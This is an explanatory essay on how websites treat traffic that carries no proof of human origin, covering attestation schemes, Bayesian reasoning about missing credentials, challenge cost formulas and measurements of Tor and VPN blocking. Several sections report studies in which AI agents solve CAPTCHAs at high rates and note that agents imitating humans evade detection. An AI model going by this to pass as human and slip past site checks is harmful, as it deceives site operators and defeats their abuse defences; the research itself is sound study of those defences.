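# Unattested Traffic and the Burden of Proving Human Origin

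## Traffic without credentials and the choice of a default

Unattested traffic is traffic that reaches a website, platform or telephone network without proof of origin that the receiver accepts, such as a signature from a known sender, a statement from a device maker or a verified account. Both people and software produce it, and the receiving operator needs a policy for it. A default-allow policy admits it on ordinary terms until its behaviour gives a reason not to. A default-suspect policy slows, challenges or refuses it until the sender provides some proof. The choice determines who carries the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce evidence and who loses when there is none.

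### One visit to a news page

A person at home opens a private window in a browser built to resist tracking, turns on a VPN (a service that relays traffic through its own servers, hiding the visitor's network address from websites), and requests an article from a news site. The site's server has a fraction of a second to handle the request.

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a post by a company that delivers and protects websites, sorts the available evidence by where it comes from. The client cannot avoid sending some of it, such as an IP address and the details of how it sets up an encrypted connection. Those details vary between programs, so they roughly identify the software. The client volunteers other evidence, such as a login or a header naming the browser. The server observes the rest, such as the time and the location of the machine that received the request.

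For this reader, nearly all of this evidence is weak. The VPN company owns the IP address, and many other subscribers share it. The browser's protections make its fingerprint less distinctive. The client writes its own header and can put anything in it. In Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026), the header of Anthropic's hosted browsing agent reads like Chrome on Linux with the agent's name inserted. The header identifies the agent only because the operator chose to insert that name. Behaviour would be better evidence, but a first request for a single page contains hardly any, and a private window brings no cookies from earlier visits.

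The server cannot tell who sent the request, or whether the sender was a person or a program. It also cannot tell what happens to the article afterwards. Cloudflare points out that the page may appear on one person's screen, or an independent program may archive it and feed it into a larger system. Bot-detection software guesses whether a request is automated. Cloudflare's system gives each request a score from 1 to 99. Fixed rules assign a 1 to obvious automation, and a machine-learning model produces most of the other scores from features of the request.

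### Attestation and its four roles

Instead of guessing, a site can ask for proof. An attestation is a third party's signed statement that the sender passed some check, and a credential is whatever the sender presents to show it. The scheme Cloudflare describes comes from Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous tokens, and has four roles. An attester checks, for instance, that somebody solved a puzzle or that a phone runs software its maker approves. An issuer that trusts the attester gives out a credential, often a single-use token. The client (a browser or an app) holds the token and decides when to present it. The site decides which issuers to trust and how much a token from each should count.

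One company may fill several of these roles, and much of the argument in later cases depends on which ones. Splitting the roles also lets each site pick its own issuers, so the same reader with the same phone can count as attested on one site and unattested on another.

An ordinary web request involves none of this. A server can answer any well-formed request without knowing what software sent it. Cloudflare credits part of the web's success to that simplicity, which let many kinds of client exist and let the network change without every server having to keep up. Where the web does use authentication, it is mostly the site that proves its identity to the browser, with a certificate. The authorities that issue these certificates work under published policies and public logs, and face consequences when they fail. Cloudflare notes that no equivalent exists for clients. The VPN reader therefore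 lacks a credential because ordinary browsing has no step for obtaining one, not because the reader failed a test.

### From admission to refusal

A site operator who cannot tell what a request is still has to do something with it. The options run from mild to severe.

| Response | What the visitor meets | What it takes to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The page | Nothing |
| Rate-limit | The page, until too many requests come from one address or client | Waiting, or an address with few other users on it |
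| Challenge | A test before the page: a CAPTCHA, a phone scan, a face check | The ability or the equipment to pass |
| Degrade | A lesser service, such as reading without posting | Nothing, but part of the service is gone |
| Demand an account | A registration wall | An email address or phone number, sometimes an identity document |
| Refuse | A block page | Turning off the VPN, or using another network or device |

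Even a mild default, such as a rate limit, requires the operator to guess how many people share an address. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests a second. If the operator recognises an address as a VPN's, the site might allow it a hundred, because several people probably share it. That limit works for ten busy users, but if five hundred are active at once, each gets only one request every five seconds, and the limit blocks ordinary readers it was not meant to restrict.

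Challenges are the response most people know. Cloudflare's *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) reports that the company serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. At that volume, even a rare error affects many people.

The severity of a response depends on the visitor. A phone scan takes a few seconds but shuts out anyone without a suitable phone. A registration wall is a nuisance to somebody with a spare email address, but it effectively turns away a reader whose whole purpose was to leave no record. The fallback, an alternative for visitors who cannot pass the main check, therefore matters a great deal.

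Default-allow and default-suspect are regions on this scale, and the border between them depends on when a restriction applies as well as how severe it is. A rate limit on every client falls under default-allow, while a tighter limit on VPN addresses falls under default-suspect if it applies before anyone using them has done anything. Similarly, showing a CAPTCHA after forty failed logins is a response to behaviour, but showing the same CAPTCHA on a first request for a news article is a response to the lack of a credential. Many sites could sensibly use default-allow for reading and default-suspect for sign-up.

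Site owners do not always choose the default themselves. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20 per cent of the web sits behind the company's network, and that since 2025 the company has blocked AI training crawlers on all new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise. An owner who never opens the settings page has still adopted a policy. The block catches crawlers that declare themselves by name, so a site may recognise a sender and still turn it away.

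### Human, well-behaved, accountable

Arguments about bots tend to conflate three questions: whether the sender is human, whether it behaves acceptably, and whether anyone can be held accountable for what it does. The answers often differ for the same sender. A search engine's crawler that signs its requests is not human, but it usually behaves acceptably and a company is accountable for it. A person paid to post fake reviews by hand is human but misbehaves, and nobody is accountable if the account is a throwaway. The VPN reader is human and behaves well but, as far as the site can tell, is accountable to no one.

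Cloudflare's post notes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." It suggests that operators ask more specific questions than whether a visitor is human, such as whether a request is part of an attack, whether a crawler's load is in proportion to the visitors it sends back, or whether a customer would plausibly log in from a new country. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* reaches a similar view. It argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site needs to know only that a visitor stays within a reasonable rate limit. This is a version of Cloudflare's question about crawler load, and a site can answer it without knowing who the visitor is or whether they are human.

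This is right about credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk) and spam, but less convincing for the news page. An advertiser pays for a person's attention, and Cloudflare concedes that an ad-funded site needs confidence that its ads reach an end user. Ma and Wong (2026), in *Bots outnumber humans online*, likewise argue, from the publishers' side, that bots do not interact with ads as people do, so a site living on advertising loses money on them however well they behave. Such a site is therefore concerned first with whether a visitor brings in revenue.

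A credential usually answers only one of the three questions. A crawler's signature shows who sent the request, but not whether the crawling is excessive. A token for a solved puzzle shows that a person or program solved it earlier. Device attestation shows that a phone runs approved software, and the site infers from this that the phone has a human owner. Disputes about whether a check "works" often arise because a site has treated the answer to one question as the answer to another.

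### Why suspicion has grown

Arguments for a stricter default most often cite the share of traffic that comes from bots. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted data from Radar, the company's public statistics service, in which bots made 57.4 per cent of requests for web pages and humans 42.6 per cent. He had not expected bots to overtake humans until 2027. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) still cited that split in November. Weiss and colleagues state the finding more broadly, saying that bots produce more than half of all Internet traffic.

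Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* defines the measure more narrowly, as a share of HTTP requests for HTML pages, which leaves out video streams, images and most of what phone apps send and receive. The share is also an estimate made by the detection software. According to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*, a request with a score below 30 counts as a bot and one with a score of 30 or more as a human. A VPN user mistaken for a script therefore adds to the bot share, and an AI agent mistaken for a person adds to the human share, so the number cannot serve as independent evidence that suspicion is accurate. It is also doubtful that the bots' lead is new, since VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* reports that, in Cloudflare's own review of 2025, non-AI bots were already ahead of humans at the start of that year.

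Other companies count differently but report similar figures. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at just over 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent the year before. Fastly (2026), a delivery network like Cloudflare, reports 51 per cent human traffic, 48 per cent unwanted bots and 1 per cent wanted bots. All three companies sell protection against bots, which is a reason for some caution, though it is unlikely that they all invented the same trend.

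Business Standard's *Bots dominate web traffic as AI reshapes online threat landscape* splits the Imperva total into verified bots, at 13 per cent of traffic, and "bad or unverified" bots, at 40 per cent. An unverified bot may be an attacker, or it may be a student's script or a small archive's crawler that was never registered with anyone. The statistic groups them together, and the newspaper describes the whole 40 per cent as potentially malicious, so unverified bots are classed as suspect before any site owner decides how to treat them.

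Browser-based AI agents add a different kind of pressure. Older crawlers fetch pages in bulk, often under a published name, while these agents drive an ordinary browser for one user, comparing prices or filling in a form. They still produce little traffic. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome, another bot-detection firm, recorded 58.2 million requests from such browsers on its network in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. The network carried nearly 25 billion AI agent requests of all kinds over the quarter, so even September's browser requests were less than one per cent of the monthly average. The true figure may be higher, because detection systems count only automation that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, notes that agents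 imitating human behaviour routinely evade detection.

These agents are hard to tell from human visitors by network address. Meta's agent Muse, which accounted for a third of DataDome's September figure, runs in a browser on a rented cloud machine, and 99.3 per cent of its sampled requests came from cloud and delivery-network addresses. VPN servers are also commonly in data centres. A site that distrusts data-centre addresses in order to catch Muse will also catch readers who use VPNs, and it will miss an agent running on a laptop at home.

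Websites have less evidence than they used to for telling people from programs, partly because privacy-minded browsers remove third-party cookies, restrict fingerprinting and hide IP addresses to defeat trackers. Anti-abuse systems relied on the same signals, so visitors who protect their privacy look more like bots and are treated worse. In a technical companion to its post, Mozilla describes how people who browse a news site in a private window or shop over a VPN run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs, which bots now solve faster than people do.

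If detection keeps getting less effective, Cloudflare expects sites to start requiring an account to view any content, even free articles, or tying access to a stable identifier. Cloudflare and Mozilla are working with other browser makers on an anonymous alternative called PACT, but both companies have products that depend on the open web, and so far they have published only a design, not a working system. For now, operators choose from the scale above using the signals they have.

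### Who arrives without a credential

Four groups of people feel that choice most, and they lack credentials for different reasons.

Privacy-seekers, like the reader in the example, could often produce a credential but would rather not. They use VPNs, private windows and tracking protection against advertisers and data brokers, and each removes something the site would have used to recognise them. A default-suspect policy mostly causes them friction, but it also tempts them to switch the protection off.

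Users of anonymity tools have more at stake. Tor, the best known, passes traffic through a chain of relays so that no single relay knows both who is asking and what they are asking for. Some of its users are just careful, but others would be in danger if a government or an abuser identified them. All of them reach websites through a limited set of shared addresses, so one person's abuse counts against everyone else on the same relay. Registering an account under a real name would take away the anonymity they use Tor to get.

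People without accepted identity documents may be willing to identify themselves, but they cannot do so in the form a check requires. They never had documents, have lost them, or hold ones that the checking company does not accept. Rate limits and puzzles affect them no more than anyone else, but a site that asks for a passport scan excludes them unless it offers an alternative.

Proof that comes from hardware is a problem for users of older or independent devices. A phone may be too old to support device attestation, or its owner may have installed an operating system that the manufacturer does not approve. Cloudflare, which issues tokens, acknowledges that giving them only to attested devices "excludes older devices and their users", and that requiring an Apple or Google account excludes people on less common platforms. These users may be willing to be identified and may behave well, but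 still have no way to obtain the signature the site requires.

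## What a missing credential tells a site

How much a site can infer from a missing credential depends on who else lacks one. The absence means very little when hardly anybody carries a credential, but it is strong evidence of a bot when nearly every person carries one and nearly every bot does not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the exact probability that the visitor is a bot.

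### An invented site

Suppose a site gets 1,000,000 visits, 700,000 from people and 300,000 from abusive bots (these numbers are invented). An operator who knows nothing else about a visit should put the chance that it came from a bot at 30 per cent.

Suppose a site gets visits from 700,000 people and 300,000 bots, counting each visit as a separate visitor, and 60 per cent of the people and 5 per cent of the bots carry a credential that the site accepts. The visitors without one are 280,000 people and 285,000 bots, so bots make 50.4 per cent of unattested visits. If the share of people with the credential rises to 95 per cent and the bots stay as they were, only 35,000 people remain in the unattested group, and the bots' share of it rises to 89.1 per cent. Those 35,000 people look more suspicious than before only because 245,000 others have left the group.

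Bot operators will probably respond by obtaining credentials too. If half the bots obtain them, bots' share of unattested visits falls to 81.1 per cent and their share of attested visits rises to 18.4 per cent.

| People with a credential | Bots with a credential | Unattested people | Unattested bots | Bot share, unattested | Bot share, attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 280,000 | 285,000 | 50.4% | 3.4% |
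| 95% | 5% | 35,000 | 285,000 | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 50% | 35,000 | 150,000 | 81.1% | 18.4% |

The odds that a visitor without a credential is a bot equal the odds before looking at credentials, here 3 to 7, multiplied by the share of bots without a credential divided by the share of people without one. That ratio of shares is about 2.4 in the first row, 19 in the second and 10 in the third. Getting credentials to more people raises it a great deal because the share of people without one is the denominator.

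Wider adoption therefore reduces the number of people wrongly refused but leaves each of them worse off. A site that refused all unattested visits would turn away 280,000 people in the first case and 35,000 in the second. In the first case, about half of the refusals would be wrong, and the operator would hear complaints. In the second, almost nine in ten would be right, so the people wrongly refused would find it much harder to argue that the policy is unreasonable. The third row is worse for everyone except the bot operators, because the credential has lost much of its value, yet people without it are still under heavy suspicion.

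A real operator does not know the inputs this precisely, and the result depends heavily on the starting share, which is only an estimate. Replacing 30 per cent with Cloudflare's 57.4 would raise the first row's result from 50.4 per cent to about 76, though Cloudflare's figure includes search crawlers and other bots that a site may want. The dispute over how much Tor traffic is malicious is also about the starting share.

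### When refusal is worth its cost

A probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that a visit comes from a bot, C the cost of refusing a person and H the harm of admitting a bot. Admitting the visit costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)C. Refusal is the cheaper choice when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

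p > C / (C + H)

For a news page, turning away a reader might be nine times as bad as serving an article to a scraper. With C = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the site should admit unattested visits in all three rows of the table, although the bot share in the second row is only just below the threshold. If adoption rose from 95 to about 95.5 per cent, the bot share would pass 90 per cent and, under the rule, the site should refuse all unattested visits, including those from the roughly 31,700 people still without attestation.

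For a page that moves money, C might be 1 and H might be 99, which puts the threshold at 1 per cent. Unattested traffic is far above that, and so is attested traffic, at 3.4 per cent bots. A site that applied the rule literally would refuse everyone. In practice it has to screen every visitor by some further means, with or without a credential. To bring attested traffic under 1 per cent bots in the first scenario, the issuer would have to keep credentials from all but 1.4 per cent of bots, instead of the 5 per cent allowed in the example. The same difficulty arises in arguments from catastrophic harm, where H is enormous.

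The formula doesn't specify whose losses to include in C. An operator will naturally count the lost advertising or the lost sale. The refused person may lose much more, such as a benefits application or access to a news source their government blocks, and none of that appears in the site's accounts. Two operators with identical traffic can therefore apply the formula correctly and reach opposite policies if they count different losses.

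Many sites probably never do this calculation. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press history of the technique, reports that the current version of Google's reCAPTCHA gives each visitor a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), and that most sites using it set the cut-off at 0.5. If the score were a true probability, that cut-off would be right only for the few sites where refusing a person does as much harm as admitting a bot.

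### Adding a challenge

Between admitting and refusing lies the challenge, which costs people effort and lets some bots through. Let q be the share of bots that pass it, f the share of people who fail it, and c the effort it costs each person. Open admission costs pH per visit, as before. With a challenge, the bots that pass cost pqH, and the people cost (1 − p)(c + fC), because each of them spends the effort and a fraction f of them end up refused. The challenge beats open admission when:

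p(1 − q)H > (1 − p)(c + fC)

The first row of the table gives p = 0.504, and the news page's values are H = 1 and C = 9. If the effort is c = 0.05 and one person in twenty fails the challenge (f = 0.05), the right-hand side is 0.248. If a fifth of bots pass (q = 0.2), the left-hand side is 0.403 and the challenge is worth having. If nine tenths pass (q = 0.9), the left-hand side is 0.050 and the site would do better to remove the challenge. The break-even point is q of about 0.51.

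Most of the burden on people comes from failing the challenge. In the example, fC contributes 0.45 and the effort, c, only 0.05, so making a challenge easier to pass helps more than making it quicker. Rijo reports Cloudflare's claim that its Turnstile product cut the average challenge time from 32 seconds to about one. Cutting c by the same proportion would move the break-even point only from 51 per cent of bots to about 56.

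Adoption also affects whether the challenge is worth using. In the second row, where p is 0.891, the same challenge with q = 0.9 becomes worthwhile again because 0.089 exceeds 0.055. The unattested group now includes so few people that their trouble adds little to the total. An operator following the formula would therefore drop a nearly useless puzzle when 280,000 people had to solve it and bring it back when only 35,000 did.

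### How many bots pass

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent independent evidence on q. It tested eight AI models on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA, with each model seeing the page and clicking or dragging as a user would. On clean pages of ordinary difficulty, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 90 per cent on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 74 per cent, GPT-5.4 70 per cent, and the weakest model 9 per cent. Four models made no mistakes in copying out distorted text, the original form of the test. Clicking a series of icons in the correct order was much harder, and even the best model succeeded only 56 per cent of the time.

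Clutter around the puzzle lowered the leader's score to 79 per cent, and harder versions of five of the puzzles lowered it to 62. The largest drop came when the test also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with somebody solving the puzzle. On the eight types that supported this check, Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 24 per cent, and the best score, Gemini's, was 45 per cent. By the arithmetic above, the news page would do better without a challenge that 90 per cent of bots pass, but one that stops 55 per cent of them is still slightly better than none.

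*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people and AI agents on two image-grid challenge formats and found no statistically significant difference in how often they succeeded. However, the order in which they clicked the tiles reliably told them apart. A site can therefore learn more from how a visitor solves a challenge than from the answer. But watching how visitors solve it means collecting behavioural data, which people seeking privacy are trying to avoid.

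These figures have changed quickly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested browser agents on 20 types of modern puzzle, and all of them fell well short of the human average of 93.3 per cent. Less than a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading models solved one common puzzle type every time and a harder one, Bingo, 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Liu, Luo and colleagues then designed 27 new puzzle types around things agents do badly, such as following motion or keeping a running count. People solved nearly all of these, while agents solved fewer than 10 per cent on the first try.

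That would be an excellent question, but it is unlikely to last. Liu and colleagues themselves describe how distorted text, then object recognition, then logic puzzles each worked until models could solve them. The models in both 2026 studies are no longer the newest, so the published pass rates are more likely to be too low than too high for current agents.

The evidence is thinner for a deployed product. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* ran three older models against Google's reCAPTCHA v2 on Google's own demonstration page. Over 75 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 per cent and GPT-5 in 28 per cent. The sample is small, and Roundtable has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail because it sells a competing way of verifying humans. Agents could try several puzzles per trial, and no model passed more than 56 per cent of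 even the easiest type of puzzle. A bot that may retry will therefore have a much higher q than its score on a single puzzle suggests. If attempts were independent, a bot with a 45 per cent chance on each would get through within five attempts 95 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50 per cent pass rate is a critical failure, since one success may be enough to reach sensitive data. That is true where H is large. On the news page, each extra bot does a little more harm, so stopping half of them has some value.

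q is the pass rate of the bots that actually visit, so the best agent's score should not be used for it either. Many of those bots are simple scripts that cannot solve anything, but their operators can buy solutions. Rijo gives the advertised price of commercial solving for reCAPTCHA v2 as $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand, with human workers behind the automation. An operator can afford to pass if a page is worth a third of a cent to them, so a puzzle mostly filters out bots whose operators have little to gain.

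### How many people fail

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) report the most realistic data on human users in *Dazed & Confused*. They ran reCAPTCHA v2 on a live account-creation and password-recovery service at a California university for about 13 months, without telling the more than 3,600 users that they were in a study. Four fifths of sessions needed only a click on a checkbox, which took 1.85 seconds on average. When an image puzzle followed, the average was 10.3 seconds. Users solved 93 per cent of the image puzzles correctly, and after retries only 19 of 9,538 sessions ended in failure.

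That is an f of 0.2 per cent, far below the 5 per cent in the example. At that rate, the news page's challenge would be worth having even if 90 per cent of bots passed. But the users were mostly computing students who needed the account, and they used the easiest setting. The researchers call the sample optimistic.

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, tested a broader group of 1,400 paid online workers, who solved ten puzzles each. Image puzzles took them roughly 15 to 32 seconds, and one family of game-like puzzles took up to 42. Accuracy on images was between 71 and 81 per cent. For distorted text, the researchers had only the rate at which participants agreed on the answer, which was 50 to 84 per cent, and higher if capitalisation was ignored. Averaged over all puzzle types, participants took 0.09 seconds longer for each additional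 year of age. The researchers also collected published results for specialised solving programs, whose accuracy ranged from 85 to 100 per cent, so purpose-built software had already beaten the tests at which general-purpose agents did badly in 2025.

These accuracy figures overstate f, because a visitor who gets one puzzle wrong has not yet been refused. But the site loses visitors who give up at the puzzle as well as those who fail it. In a follow-up study by the same team, 174 of 574 participants abandoned the task. Those who believed they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, but they also had more work to do, so the puzzles cannot account for all the departures. If f were 30 per cent, the news page's challenge would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every bot. With these costs, the same is true of any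 f above about 11 per cent.

Neither study measured f for people who arrive without a credential, the group that matters most here. Their f is probably higher than average, because someone on an old phone or behind a shared address is likely to get more and harder puzzles, and will have less capable equipment for solving them.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a usage figure for 2010. It works out to about six seconds per session, or 1.2 cents in wages, which is between four and twelve times what a bot operator pays at the solving prices. CAPTCHAs rested on the opposite assumption, that a test would be easy for a person and hard for software.

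### Unraveling

In the example, the share of people with a credential was fixed. But how a site handles unattested visitors also affects how many people get one, and economists have a well-known account of where that can lead.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but does not have to. Suppose there are ten sellers, with qualities from 1 to 10. Buyers who hear nothing assume the average, 5.5, so every seller above that has a reason to provide proof. The average of the silent sellers is then 3, so those at 4 and 5 provide proof too. That lowers the average to 2, and the process continues until only the worst seller, who gains nothing by disclosing, stays silent. The others disclose without any law requiring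 it, and buyers are right to assume the worst about a seller who doesn't.

Peppet (2011) applied this to personal information in *Unraveling Privacy*. He argued that people with clean medical records or high credit scores will volunteer them in return for better terms, and that everyone else must then do the same or let others draw conclusions from their silence. Disclosure that began as a free choice becomes almost compulsory. Privacy law that focuses on stopping companies from taking data without consent does little about this, because the people disclosing have consented.

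Suppose that 245,000 of the invented site's 280,000 people without a credential could get one but prefer not to, and the other 35,000 cannot. The site sees that half of its unattested traffic is bots and adds a challenge. Some mildly reluctant people get the credential to avoid the puzzles. If 140,000 do, the bot share of the remaining unattested traffic rises to 67 per cent, and the site makes the challenge harder, which persuades more people to switch. If all 245,000 eventually do, the site's figures match the second row of the table. Each person who switches makes a reasonable choice, but it leaves those who remain slightly more suspect.

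The sellers' result depends on strong assumptions: proof costs nothing, every seller has it, and the buyer knows they all do. When these assumptions fail, unraveling is incomplete.

If proving they are human is burdensome, some people with nothing to hide will not do it, even if the site would treat them better. Someone who wants privacy may prefer a few extra puzzles to having the visit linked to their real identity. When many such people browse without a credential, bots make up a smaller share of unattested traffic, which protects the other people in that group. An anonymous credential makes proof less burdensome, which helps those who adopt it but leaves fewer people in the unattested group and so weakens the protection for those who still refuse.

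If some people cannot obtain proof at all, a missing credential no longer implies that the sender has something to hide, and a careful receiver should not assume the worst. In a market, the buyer can offer a middling price, which preserves much of the trade. A website has less room to compromise because it must decide whether to serve a page. The site may know that the 35,000 innocent people exist, but they share the unattested group with 285,000 bots, and the formula depends on the proportion of bots in that group.

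The site may also be unable to tell whether a visitor cannot provide a credential or chooses not to. A request from a person whose phone is too old for attestation looks the same as one from a person who has switched attestation off, so a site that makes allowances for the first must make them for the second. Bots can claim the same allowance, so a site can offer it only with a fallback check that people without a credential can pass and most bots cannot.

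## How websites treat Tor and VPN users

A request sent through Tor passes through three volunteer-run relays, and the website sees only the address of the last one, the exit. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) found about 900 working exits in August 2015, when Tor had more than two million daily users. The list of exits is public because Tor's software needs it, so any site can check whether a visitor is using Tor.

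A website that records abuse by IP address gives everyone using a Tor exit the same reputation. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* that a single long-running exit, TorLand1, served about 59,000 simultaneous users on an average day. Its operator received roughly one abuse complaint every six days. Many victims never complain, but even if only one incident in a hundred led to a complaint, there would be about 17 incidents a day among tens of thousands of users.

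VPN subscribers share addresses much as Tor users do, but one company runs the servers and may be able to identify an abusive customer. Mobile carriers and some broadband providers may also put many subscribers behind a single public address, because IPv4 addresses, which are still widely used, have run short. These subscribers did not ask for anonymity and usually don't know they share an address, but a site that blocks one of them for abuse may block the others too.

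An IP address shared by many users does not always get a bad reputation. Singh and colleagues checked commercial blacklists, which sites use to screen visitors, and found 88 per cent of Tor relays on at least one of them. The figure was 69 per cent for the servers of HMA, a commercial VPN, but only 9 per cent for those of VPN Gate, a free service that relies on volunteers' machines. The two VPNs differ so much that it is hard to predict how sites will treat a visitor from VPN use alone.

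### Measuring the blocks

Before 2016, most of the evidence that websites blocked Tor came from lists compiled by frustrated Tor users. Over five days in August 2015, Khattak and colleagues measured blocking by loading the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites in the Alexa ranking, both through every Tor exit they could reach and without Tor. They counted a site as blocking Tor if its page loaded normally without Tor but returned an error through it.

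On average, 3.67 per cent of the sites, or about 37, blocked any given Tor exit. Which sites did so varied by exit, and no site blocked them all. About 16 sites blocked more than 60 per cent of exits, another 69 or so blocked between 10 and 50 per cent, and around 150 blocked fewer than 10 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the sites therefore turned away some Tor users, and the same person could read a page through one exit and later get an error through another.

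Khattak and colleagues also used data from OONI, a project whose volunteers run software that tests for internet censorship. The software requests each page twice within a few seconds, once through Tor and once directly. OONI wanted to find pages that loaded only over Tor, while the researchers looked for pages that loaded only directly. Their data included 1.7 million pairs of requests to 2,387 web addresses, made between September 2014 and July 2015.

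| Result of the paired requests | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 84.4% |
| Only the Tor request failed | 6.8% |
| Only the direct request failed | 1.8% |
| Both failed | 7.1% |

Some of the 6.8 per cent must be ordinary network trouble, and Tor is slow enough to cause timeouts by itself. The most reliable part of that figure is the 3.5 per cent of pairs in which the server answered the Tor request with an error or a block page. This is close to the 3.67 per cent from the scan, although the two methods covered different sites and periods.

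Some servers refused connections from Tor before a user could request a web page. The team tried to connect to nearly every IPv4 address from four Tor exit nodes, and at least 1.3 million addresses that accepted connections from elsewhere rejected those from Tor. Some of these belonged to internet providers in China and Iran, where the blocking may be a side effect of national censorship.

Tests that load only home pages also understate how much websites restrict Tor users. Google's home page loaded through every exit node, but a Google search failed through 23 to 40 per cent of them, depending on the day. Bank of America let Tor users see its site but not log in.

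Singh and colleagues therefore built a crawler that used search boxes and login forms, and they counted CAPTCHAs as well as outright blocks. They found discrimination against Tor on 20 per cent of front-page loads at the 500 most popular sites, and higher rates for searching and logging in. The front-page rate is about five times the one reported two years earlier, but the figures are not directly comparable because the earlier study used a different list of sites and a simpler crawler, which Singh and colleagues showed had missed many blocks.

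They also ran ten exits and recorded failures but not users' identities. Between 16 and 33 per cent of unencrypted web requests to popular sites failed, as did between 35 and 50 per cent of attempts to set up an encrypted connection. These failures suggest how unreliable browsing over Tor was at the time, though not all of them were blocks.

### Blocked by policy or by score

A Tor user who gets an error page usually can't tell whether the site has a policy against Tor or an automated system has given the exit relay a bad score, though researchers can sometimes tell from the pattern of blocks.

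A site that wants to block Tor can use the public list of exits to refuse nearly all of them, new or old. In the OONI data, Yelp refused 96 per cent of Tor requests and 1 per cent of direct ones. Convio, a web host, returned a page with the message "Tor IP not allowed". Fox News had admitted Tor users before January 2015, when it began showing all of them a block page.

Automated systems score each address by the traffic it has sent. Old and busy Tor exits have had more opportunity to attract abuse, so they should be blocked more often. This was true at 4chan, a Cloudflare customer, where the odds of a block nearly doubled with each additional percentage point of Tor traffic that an exit handled and rose by about 0.4 per cent with each day of its age. Neither 4chan nor Change.org, another Cloudflare customer, blocked any exit younger than about 30 days. But age and traffic had no significant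 effect across all the sites together, probably because the sites used such different methods.

Cloudflare's system accounted for 2.5 of the 3.5 percentage points of error and block pages in the OONI data. The company turned it on by default, so many site owners had probably never decided how to treat Tor users. At one point Cloudflare's blocking rate fell sharply while everyone else's stayed the same, which Khattak and colleagues thought might reflect a change of policy. If so, one company had changed how many sites treated Tor users.

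Blacklists can list Tor exits as a matter of policy or in response to abuse. Singh and colleagues found that 7 per cent of blacklists added exits soon after Tor published the addresses, which suggests a policy against Tor. Refusing to carry some kinds of traffic didn't help exit operators stay off the lists, apparently because most of the abuse travels over the ordinary web, which every useful exit has to carry.

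For an individual Tor user, a reputation score is closer to default-suspect than to default-allow. The score responds to bad behaviour, as a default-allow system would, but the behaviour was someone else's, and the restriction applies before the new visitor has done anything.

Most people using an IP address with a bad reputation still have a way to show they are legitimate. In *The Trouble with Tor*, Matthew Prince gives the example of a coffee shop that only hackers use. Its wifi address will have a bad reputation, but Cloudflare can still trust a visitor if it has seen their browser behave normally on other sites. Tor Browser prevents anyone from building up such a record because its users don't want to be tracked from site to site. Prince wrote that Cloudflare could probably get around this protection but chose not to. The company was left to judge Tor visitors by the reputation of the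 exit node and the contents of their requests.

### The 94 per cent dispute

In March 2016, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, answered Tor users' complaints about constant CAPTCHAs by reporting that 94 per cent of the requests Cloudflare saw from Tor were "per se malicious". He meant automated requests designed to harm Cloudflare's customers, such as comment spam, scans for security holes, fraudulent clicks on ads, scraping and attempts to break into accounts.

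The Tor Project, which develops Tor, called the 94 per cent figure unlikely in *The Trouble with CloudFlare* and asked for the evidence. It suspected that Cloudflare had counted all traffic from any address that had ever sent spam. If so, the figure would include many requests from ordinary readers who shared an exit with a spammer. Prince's post explains how Cloudflare scores addresses but not how it classified the requests, so outsiders could not check.

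Singh and colleagues collected very different figures reported by other companies. Distil Networks, a bot-detection firm, classed 48 per cent of Tor requests as malicious, compared with 38 per cent of other requests. Akamai, a content delivery network that competes with Cloudflare, found that a request from a Tor address was 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from another address. Imperva's measure of attacks from Tor fell from 48.5 per cent to 6.8 per cent when the company excluded well-known attack programs, which a site can recognise without looking at the address.

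These differences are large enough to reverse a site's policy. The news page in the earlier example should refuse visitors who are more than 90 per cent likely to be bots. Its operator would refuse Tor traffic if they believed Cloudflare's figure, but admit it if they believed Distil's.

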